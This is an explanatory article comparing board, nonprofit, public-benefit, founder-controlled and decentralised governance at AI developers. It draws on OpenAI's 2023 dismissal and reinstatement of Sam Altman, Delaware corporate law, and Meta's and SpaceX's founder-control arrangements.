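# Can decentralised governance stop a single board from deciding alone at an AI developer? A comparison with corporate, nonprofit and public-benefit control

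## What does it mean for one board to decide alone?

Corporate governance is the rules and practices that determine who can make decisions for a company, who can block those decisions and who answers for them. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, a few people hold much of that authority. In November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without needing consent from investors or staff. He returned within days. Critics of such concentrated control have proposed limits ranging from trusts that can pick directors to votes by thousands of users. Comparing these proposals requires knowing which powers each person or group holds, because people who argue about "control" of an AI company often mean different powers.

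### Directors, managers and owners

A board of directors is a small group of people who together hold the legal authority to run a company. It acts by voting, and a single director normally has no power to give orders. OpenAI's nonprofit, like many American companies, incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board unless the certificate of incorporation (the founding document, or charter) provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law because it gives power over management to the directors rather than the stockholders.

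Management means the chief executive and the other officers, who run the business day to day and report to the board. The owners are the stockholders. They own whatever is left after the company pays everyone else, but they normally vote only on who sits on the board, on mergers and on some other large changes. A nonprofit has directors and managers but no owners, so nobody outside the board can vote on these matters unless the founding documents give them that right.

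Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, tried to explain why so many organisations are structured this way. They split a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the results and setting rewards. Managers usually know most about the business, so they propose and carry out decisions. But they are spending other people's money, so a different group should approve and check. At the top of large companies, partnerships and nonprofits, Fama and Jensen found a board that did the approving and checking, always with the power to hire, dismiss and pay the top managers. Stock market companies have a further check on the board, because an outsider who buys enough shares can remove the directors. Nonprofits lack this check because they have no shares to buy.

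Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and those it serves, or for a charity's purpose. According to *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the state, the duty of loyalty means directors must not put their own interests ahead of the corporation's. The duty of care means they must inform themselves before they decide, though courts typically step in only over gross negligence. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm commenting on the OpenAI affair, notes that Delaware applies largely the same standards to nonprofit directors. The management scholar who discussed the affair for Digital Planet, a Tufts University research site, adds a duty of obedience to the organisation's mission.

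All this restrains a board less than a newcomer might expect. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors decided properly, without judging whether the decision was wise, if most of them had no conflict of interest and they acted carefully and in good faith. If a board dismisses a good chief executive for a reason it honestly believes and has properly investigated, it has probably broken no law, even if the reason is mistaken. Fiduciary duty also does not generally require directors to get anyone else's permission.

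### The decisions at stake

A decision is unilateral if a single body can make it and carry it out without any other body's consent. That body may be one founder or a board of twelve.

At an AI developer, the question arises for decisions about leadership and safety. Leadership decisions cover appointing and dismissing the chief executive, and electing and removing directors. Safety decisions cover whether to train a model, let staff use it internally, release it, and later pause or withdraw it.

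Boards usually choose the chief executive themselves, but safety decisions tend to start lower in the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. An internal advisory group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can halt the release. The board's role at Anthropic is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for such a decision to go to the board. So a board may have full power over the chief executive and still play no part in a particular release.

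### Five powers that go by the name of control

A tennis club can illustrate the different powers. The committee uses the power to start a decision when it resolves to replace a grass court with clay. The treasurer uses the power to block by refusing to sign the cheque, since the bank requires two signatures. The members use the power to replace when they vote the committee out at the annual meeting. The new committee uses the power to reverse when it cancels the contractor, though this achieves much less if the grass has already been dug up. A member who sues because the old committee never called a proper meeting is asking a judge to use the power to enforce. Software can also enforce a rule, as when the club's booking system rejects any request for a third hour on court.

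Different people can hold these powers, and holding one may not bring the others. *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013), a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, concerned a board that had dismissed its chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, although he held a majority of the company's votes. Klaassen then tried to replace directors by signing a document that purported to remove two of them and fill three seats. Each side disputed the other's act, and neither could settle who was chief executive without a court to enforce the rules.

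The powers can also be exercised years apart. By February 2016 resignations had left George Farley as the only director of Applied Energetics, a small defence company whose board had three seats. He issued himself 25 million shares and set himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Outside lawyers worked on the paperwork and never questioned his authority. Holders of 58% of the stock removed him in March 2018 and filled all three seats, but this did not by itself cancel his shares. In August 2020 the same judge ruled in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020) that the share issue and the salary had been invalid from the start, because one director out of three seats was too few to act. He also held that the court had the power to validate them later. A delay of four and a half years is tolerable in a dispute over shares, but a model that a company released in breach of its own rules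 could reach millions of users long before a court ruled on the release.

### How few votes it takes

Under Delaware's default rule, a quorum is a majority of all board seats, including vacant ones, and a vote counts only if at least that many directors attend. A majority of those present then decides. On a board with six seats, at least four directors must attend. Three votes are enough if four or five attend, and four are needed if all six do.

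If three of its six seats are empty, such a board cannot reach a quorum, and the remaining directors may only fill the vacancies. OpenAI's nonprofit chose a different rule. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator, includes bylaws from January 2016 that set the quorum at a majority of the directors "then in office". Under that rule, if three of six seats fell vacant, two directors would form a quorum and their two votes would decide. Two is also the lowest quorum that the Delaware Code lets bylaws set for a six-seat board, because the minimum is one third of the seats.

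| Board with six seats | Votes needed, Delaware default | Votes needed, OpenAI's 2016 bylaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six in office, six present | 4 | 4 |
| Six in office, four present | 3 | 3 |
| Three in office, three present | Cannot act, except to fill vacancies | 2 |
| Three in office, two present | Cannot act, except to fill vacancies | 2 |

Besides setting a low quorum, the 2016 bylaws made the directors the nonprofit's only members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, so the board chose its own directors. The board could also dismiss any officer with or without cause. But a director was easier to remove than the chief executive. To dismiss an officer, the directors ordinarily needed either a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice if given by telephone or electronically, or the written consent of every director. Acting as members, they could remove a director without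 a meeting or notice if a majority signed a written consent.

Those rules may not have been in force in 2023. The board had eight members in 2019, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. That is one more than the 2016 text allowed, which suggests that OpenAI had amended the text by then.

Bylaws can raise the share of votes a board needs to make a decision, as well as lower it. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade newsletter's item on court papers, reports that since October 2025, dismissing the chief executive of OpenAI's business has required the votes of two thirds of its non-employee directors. The analysis came from an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against Altman, so this is a second-hand account of one side's interpretation.

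### Four arrangements

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the board and the board picks the chief executive. A founder who keeps a majority of the votes can usually replace the directors and, through them, the management.

A nonprofit board must serve the organisation's purpose and does not answer to stockholders. OpenAI had such a board in 2023, and its investors could not vote to remove the directors (Fortune, 2023). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a separate business, OpenAI Group, and can remove them. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors, in some decisions, to consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests.

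A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic also has a mission trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake. The trust appoints and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

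Decentralised governance replaces the single board with binding votes by many holders, members or users, or by delegates they assign their votes to. The best-known form is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, in which software on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain) typically weights votes by the number of tokens each person holds.

### Many voters or several bodies

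Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguished three meanings of "decentralised" in an essay reprinted by FEE, an American educational foundation. The first concerns how many physical computers make up a system, the second whether its data and interface look like a single object or a swarm, and the third, the political meaning, how many people or organisations ultimately control the computers. Buterin treats the three as largely independent, so a network may run on thousands of machines while a handful of people control it. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain projects, uses only the political meaning and defines decentralisation as the spread of power across a large, representative base of independent people.

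Both definitions are mainly about how many people share power. Dividing power is a different idea. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (online 2009), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as an individual or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A group that decides by majority counts as one veto player, however large it is. So if a million users vote on a release and nobody else has to agree, there is only one veto player, and the majority's decision is as unilateral as a board's. If two engineers must both approve the release, there are two veto players.

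Dividing power among many voters or several bodies can fail unnoticed. Having many voters is no restraint if one group holds most of the votes. Anthropic's founders, if they stay together, can carry any general stockholder vote that needs only a simple majority, however many other people buy shares. Dividing power between bodies also fails if the same people fill them. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws gave separate powers to members and directors, but defined them as the same people. The overlap is smaller today, but many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board.

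The effect of a veto also depends on which decision it can block. If two bodies must both approve a release, either can keep a dangerous model off the market, but if both must approve a withdrawal, either can keep it on sale. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI and California's attorney general deliberately allowed the committee to make this decision unilaterally.

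## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023?

The four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 agreed within five days to take him back, and three of the four left the board. No investor or employee had a legal right to overrule them, so they reversed their decision under other kinds of pressure.

### The board before the dismissal

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, called this a fairly small and inexperienced board, which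 had earlier included better-known people such as Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He said so under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from being a nonprofit. According to the partial text posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, removal had not seemed feasible to him until several directors left in quick succession, and he had been waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

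After Ilya Sutskever raised his concerns with the three outside directors, they asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and sent it only to them, by disappearing email. He feared that the memo would leak, and that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if Altman learned of them. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

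Toner gave a similar account of the start, testifying that Sutskever approached her first (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She also testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little.

### From the signing to the return

Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on Thursday 16 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call without Brockman. Altman testified that he warned them a blog post would be "a terrible way to execute it", and that they replied it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026).

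OpenAI (2023) published the post on Friday 17 November. The board's only stated reason was that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave no example. The directors had also removed Brockman from the board. They expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

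Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard about the dismissal one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report cited in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). The other large investors had no say either.

Over the weekend the directors held a call with the leaders of Anthropic about a merger, which came to nothing. They also negotiated with Altman, who later complained to Murati by text that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Murati wanted to rehire Altman and Brockman in different roles. On Sunday 19 November the board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and said in a statement that it stood by its decision to dismiss Altman. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors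 gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

By Monday Nadella had committed to hiring Altman and Brockman, and he said any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave was welcome at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. That evening Confino counted more than 700 signatures from a staff of roughly 750, and Field gives a later total of more than 750. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever, who had helped bring about the dismissal, also signed, three days after it was announced.

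On Tuesday 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair alongside Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Nadella and Altman discussed new directors by text message, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, so Microsoft, an investor with no formal vote, had at least some part in talks about the board's membership. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, when three new directors also joined.

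### What the bylaws allowed

Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, the four directors could have acted without a meeting and without telling Altman or Brockman, provided they took the steps in the right order. OpenAI had probably amended those bylaws by 2023.

Under those rules, a majority of the members could remove a director by signing, but dismissing the chief executive without a meeting required the signature of every director. The other four directors could therefore first sign to remove Altman and Brockman from the board, and then, as the only remaining directors, sign to dismiss Altman as chief executive.

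Field describes a document that all four signed, which fits this route. According to Confino, however, Brockman was removed from the board shortly after Altman's dismissal. If that was the legal order and not just the order of the announcements, Brockman was still a director when Altman was dismissed, so under the 2016 rules the four needed his signature or a properly called meeting. Later bylaws may have removed this requirement, and the law firm that reviewed the events found that the board had acted within its discretion. The board's formal power to dismiss Altman is therefore reasonably well established, but the public evidence does not settle whether every step followed the rules.

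### Who could make the decision fail

Employees had the most direct leverage, because OpenAI could not operate without them. Many commentators have pointed to their equity, which a collapse would have made worthless. Senior people could have had large sums at stake. Sutskever valued his own holding at about $7 billion in May 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Yet he testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he had not been worried about losing his equity. In their letter, the employees complained about the process and the damage to the company's work and mission. Money probably influenced some signatories, but nobody has shown how many.

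Microsoft made the employees' threat to resign believable. It supplied the computing power that OpenAI's models ran on, and Confino noted that it could withhold this, though there is little sign that it needed to. According to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*, Nadella testified that he had tried to assure Microsoft's customers that their service would continue, and around 18 November he had lawyers prepare a new company to take in OpenAI's employees. Those who resigned could therefore expect to keep doing much the same work, with the same colleagues and ample computing power.

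The other investors had a weaker hand. They could lobby, and they could refuse to put in more money if their contracts allowed it.

Murati had a different kind of practical power, because staff might have listened if she had told them that her complaints had helped persuade the directors. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team this and was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, when "she was the wind". Without her, the directors had nobody inside the company to explain their decision, and they were reluctant to explain it themselves.

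Even so, only the directors could reverse the dismissal, and they held out for a while. In the early hours of Monday, Murati told Altman that the employees' letter "wouldn't matter" to them. Had the four directors been more stubborn, they might have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost most of its staff to Microsoft. The staff and Microsoft could make the board's decision ruinous for OpenAI.

### What the review found

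In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published only a summary of the findings (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024).

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had broad discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

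WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors carried out the dismissal. They acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in their announcement, although WilmerHale judged that the announcement accurately recounted their decision and reasons.

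The review deserves some weight because the firm had access to documents and witnesses that outsiders lacked. But Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the full report. Toner and McCauley did not consider the matter closed. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes their statement that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

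### What the trial added, and what is still contested

Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026, and the evidence supported WilmerHale's criticism of the process. Sutskever said the process had been "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. His memo had suggested particular colleagues for the directors to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. He had not checked several of Murati's stories with the people involved. "It didn't occur to me", he said. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

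Whether Altman deceived the board is still in dispute. Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", Newsday reported. A pattern of many small incidents is harder to prove, or to explain in a blog post, than one serious lie. Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings" and told the jury that he "was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News reported.

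The part that safety played is also less clear than the WilmerHale summary suggests. MacLellan reported that during the crisis the company told employees the dismissal had nothing to do with safety practices. But California Insider lists concerns about safety protocols among the reasons that board members gave. In a section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that review. These accounts can be reconciled if the directors doubted what Altman told people about safety checks but did not claim that any particular product was dangerous. This reading is plausible, though no witness put it quite that way.

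The witnesses also disagree about how the directors viewed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that the others were "a lot more supportive" than he was, Toner most of all. Toner publicly called that part of his testimony false and denied having brought about the call, according to Marketing AI Institute. Lopatto reports that at trial she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". In both accounts, a handful of directors discussed over a weekend whether to put one leading AI developer under the management of another, and no one outside the board was entitled to a vote.

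### Would a DAO have prevented it?

Some people began saying that weekend that OpenAI should have been a DAO, governed by its members' votes. More joined in as events went on, according to Empower Labs, whose Chinese-language commentary appeared while the employees were still signing their letter. Forefront's *A Story of Decentralized Governance*, a newsletter published that Monday, was more cautious. It asked whether DAOs might govern open-source AI models, but expected the major developers to keep conventional boards.

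A vote among many holders probably would have prevented the dismissal, because most of the likely voters opposed it. Over nine in ten employees signed the letter. If votes had been allocated by investment, Microsoft would have had a large share, and Nadella supported Altman. But Altman would then have kept his job because he was popular, whether or not he had misled the board. The signatures are also a poor guide to an informed vote, because employees signed before the directors had made their evidence public. Showing that evidence to hundreds of voters before the vote would have meant showing it to Altman, which Sutskever was trying to avoid.

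Voting by token holders would not have changed who held the practical power either. If 51% of them had voted to dismiss Altman and most of the engineers had disagreed, Microsoft could still have hired the engineers.

Empower Labs argued more cautiously that a DAO would have avoided the episode, but mainly because OpenAI's governance was so poor that borrowing almost anything from DAOs would have helped. It complained about ordinary procedure, saying that the board had left seats empty and that some directors had settled a critical question in private, without discussing it with the full board or hearing from other interested people. It also suggested adding employee representatives to the board.

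The complaint about empty seats has the best support. Empower Labs wrote that the board once had nine members, though the correct number may be eight. Sutskever's testimony confirms that departures made the dismissal possible. Four votes would not have been a majority on a board of either size. However, a full board might have protected Altman out of friendship without weighing the evidence.

Notice and a hearing could also have changed the outcome, though less obviously. Altman and Brockman had only two of the six votes, but if Altman had persuaded Sutskever at a meeting, the vote would have been tied three to three and the motion would have failed. This is plausible because Sutskever did change sides within days. A proper inquiry might equally have helped the directors by giving them findings to show Shear, Nadella and the staff.

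None of these remedies requires a token or a blockchain, and OpenAI's directors could have written all of them into the bylaws. The settlement did not immediately follow the advice about seats. Empower Labs had warned that if the board shrank to three, two people could decide OpenAI's fate, and from Altman's return until March 2024 the board had three members: D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers.

### The case that the board worked as designed

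All of this assumes that the dismissal should have been prevented. On the opposing view, OpenAI had designed its board to make this kind of decision. The charter declared that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and a majority of the directors held no equity, so that they could overrule people who stood to gain. A board like this depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows. If its members conclude that he is withholding information, they cannot supervise him, and their main remedy is to dismiss him. On this view, OpenAI's weakness was that employees and an investor could undo the board's decision.

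Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine this being true in extreme circumstances, but did not think it was true in these.

The argument is convincing about the board's authority, and WilmerHale's conclusion on discretion supports it. It is less convincing about how the directors used that authority. They had the right to act on lost trust alone, but they relied partly on secondhand evidence and had no plan for keeping the staff. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that the board may have made the right decision and still put its mission at risk by giving up control over the direction of AI. Most of the directors who had tried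 to enforce the mission had left the board within the week.

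## What can an ordinary company board or a controlling founder decide?

Stockholders of an ordinary company, unlike OpenAI's investors in 2023, can vote out its directors. How far this restrains the board depends largely on how many people hold the votes. If thousands of investors hold them, the directors can dismiss a chief executive in one meeting and may not face a stockholder vote for months. If a founder holds most of the votes, the directors keep their seats only as long as the founder is content with them.

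### What stockholders can and cannot do

Stockholders can remove directors as well as elect them. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. The main exception is a staggered board, whose directors serve overlapping terms of two or three years. Unless the charter provides otherwise, stockholders can remove those directors only for cause, which roughly means serious misconduct.

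Directors cannot remove one another, a rule that a Delaware judge repeated in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), according to a note on the legal commentary site Mondaq. The rule did not protect directors under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws because they were also the members. In an ordinary company, the board could have taken away Altman's job and Greg Brockman's chairmanship, but both men would have kept their board seats until the stockholders removed them or their terms ended.

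Stockholders cannot normally dismiss a chief executive. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a case in which stockholders signed a document to remove one. The court found it ineffective because only the board could hire and fire officers. The law firm Hodgson Russ explains in *Gorman v. Salamone* that in 2015 the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that gave stockholders the power to remove officers, although a charter can grant it. Stockholders who objected to a model's release would face a similar limit. They would usually have to replace the directors and rely on the new ones to withdraw the model.

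### One meeting against several months

Suppose an AI developer has nine directors, including the chief executive, and no large stockholder. Under Delaware's default rules, the board could dismiss the chief executive like this:

1. A director calls a special meeting in the way the bylaws prescribe. The directors need a meeting because acting without one takes the written consent of every director, including the chief executive.
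2. At least five of the nine attend, by telephone if they like.
3. A majority of those present vote for dismissal. If only five attend, three votes are enough.
4. The directors appoint an interim chief executive before they hang up.

Stockholders can respond most quickly by written consent, under rules that follow the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*. Holders of a majority of all the votes can sign a document that removes the directors and names new ones, without a meeting or advance notice. Enough signatures must reach the company within 60 days of the first. Three funds that together held 51% could do this in a day, but a campaign among thousands of holders would probably take weeks. The company's charter can prohibit written consent.

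Unless the charter or bylaws give others the right, only the board can call a special meeting of stockholders, which needs at least 10 days' notice. Directors who have just dismissed a popular chief executive have little reason to call one, so stockholders may have to wait for the annual meeting, which could be most of a year away. If the board is divided into three groups with staggered terms, stockholders can replace only about a third of the directors each year and need two annual meetings to win a majority. At OpenAI, staff and Microsoft had no votes, but they got Altman reinstated in five days.

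### What the law asks of directors on safety

The business judgment rule gives directors wide freedom on safety, allowing caution without requiring it. Open Casebook traces the rule to the same clause that gives the board power over management. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers or carefully chosen experts. If a safety team assures the board that a model is fit for release, and the model then helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the directors are probably not liable for believing the team. The business judgment rule would also generally protect a board that delayed a profitable model because it thought the risk to the company was too great.

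Directors also have a duty of oversight, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 Delaware ruling. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious compliance problems, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety.

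By analogy, an AI developer's directors would be wise to arrange regular reports on dangerous capabilities and to act on alarming ones. But Caremark does not require them to approve each release, give a safety committee a veto or keep risk below a particular level. The duty is clearest where a company is breaking the law. If no statute forbids releasing a risky model, a court might treat the release as an ordinary business risk.

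Enforcement is slow. Investors in Meta, the owner of Facebook, sued on the company's behalf over repeated violations of users' privacy, including the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025), they also claimed that the board had improperly agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, to protect Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, from personal liability. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the investors filed their consolidated complaint in November 2021, and a ruling in May 2023 let the main claims proceed.

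The trial opened in July 2025, 29 years after the ruling that gave Caremark claims their name. It was the first to test such claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The parties settled before Zuckerberg had to testify, so the judge never decided whether the directors had failed in their duty. Meta's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) lists 11 individual defendants and a cash payment of $190 million. The prospect of such a case may make directors more attentive, but it could not stop an imminent release.

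### How a small stake becomes a majority

This changes when one person holds most of the votes. Delaware law gives each share one vote by default, but a company's charter can create a class of shares with more. Fortune (2026) reported that founders and insiders in such dual-class companies typically get 10 or 20 votes per share.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 100 with ten votes each, and the public owns 900 with one vote each. The founder then has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6%, while owning a tenth of the equity. More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the company, all in ten-vote shares, has 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*) of the votes if everyone else has one vote a share. The founder has a majority when *s* exceeds one eleventh, or about 9.1%.

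Selling shares normally weakens a founder's control, because ten-vote shares often turn into one-vote shares when the founder sells them. A company can avoid that by giving every holder one new non-voting share for each existing share. The founder can then sell the new shares without losing any votes.

| Founder's position | Part of the company owned | Part of the votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds 100 ten-vote shares | 10% | 52.6% |
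| Sells 50 of them, which become one-vote shares | 5% | 34.5% |
| Receives 100 non-voting shares and sells those instead | 5% | 52.6% |

### Meta's founder and his board

Meta proposed a plan of this kind in October 2026. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) puts Zuckerberg's share of the vote at 60.6%, held through Class B shares that carry ten votes each. If he held all the Class B shares and no others, he would need to own only about 13% of the company to have that much of the vote.

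Meta's 12 directors could still vote to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive. But under Delaware's default rules, he could then sign a written consent removing every director who had voted against him, fill their seats and have the new board reappoint him, perhaps on the same day. Fama and Jensen described a further check, that an outside buyer could take over the board, but no buyer could do so at Meta unless Zuckerberg sold.

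The share plan shows what a board can still do when bargaining with a founder like this. According to the stockholders' complaint, which Dina summarised, Zuckerberg asked in August for 20 non-voting shares for every existing share, plus a pay package. A committee of three directors called this "excessive", and the final plan gives one for one. If voting and non-voting shares are worth the same, he can sell half his stake under the final plan without losing any votes, compared with about 95% under his original request. The stockholders still accuse him of "bullying" the committee by threatening to block any issue of new voting shares and to leave California, where voters were considering a wealth tax. They also allege that the three directors were not independent of him. No court has ruled on these allegations.

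The first suit reached the Court of Chancery on 27 October. On 4 November the court refused Meta's request for a full trial before the plan's start date of 19 January 2027 and instead set an injunction hearing for early January, according to Rutz (2026) in *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. Two weeks later Meta agreed, subject to the court's approval, not to issue the shares before a trial in April. By then there were ten suits, with California's teachers' pension fund among the leading plaintiffs, according to *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* on Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian outlet relaying Bloomberg. Meta defends the plan as a way to pay for AI infrastructure without changing the balance of votes.

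Stockholders have stopped Zuckerberg before. Investors sued over an earlier plan for non-voting shares, complaining that a board committee "did not bargain hard" with him (Fortune, 2016), and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017. More recently, the Court of Chancery blocked a restructuring meant to preserve founder control at Cloudflare, an internet company, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. A deal lawyer writing in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) expects Meta's case to end differently, because Meta's charter already gives Zuckerberg his votes.

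Delaware's courts restrain controlling founders mainly when a founder has a personal interest in a deal with the company. The Delaware Code shields such a deal from most challenges if a committee of disinterested directors approves it, if a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders favour it, or if it is fair. Releasing an AI model is not usually such a deal, so a court would probably apply the business judgment rule, even if the founder had made the decision almost alone.

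### SpaceX, where the directors cannot dismiss the founder

Elon Musk has a stronger position at SpaceX, a Texas corporation that bought his AI developer, xAI, in February 2026. SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). Under the terms in its preliminary prospectus from nine days earlier, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), ordinary Class A shares carry one vote and Class B shares carry ten. Musk was to hold 91.6% of the Class B shares and about 82.4% of all votes after the offering.

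Holders of those Class B shares elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. Both classes vote together on the other three, so Musk's overall majority lets him choose those as well. Only a majority vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, so he could stay even if the other seven directors and every other stockholder wanted him removed.

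SpaceX's provision goes further than dual-class shares usually do. Boards of companies with dual-class shares typically keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, even where the founder's votes make that power hard to use, according to Deccan Chronicle. In Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the provision "not common".

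Musk can already vote some shares he has not yet earned. In January the board granted him a billion restricted Class B shares, which he keeps only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Based on the share counts in the prospectus, these shares carry roughly 15% of all votes, though he would have a comfortable majority without them.

Stockholders other than Musk would struggle to put a safety question to a vote. To submit a proposal, they must have held at least $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of them, for six months. They must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Together they hold less than 18%, so they cannot meet that condition without soliciting Musk.

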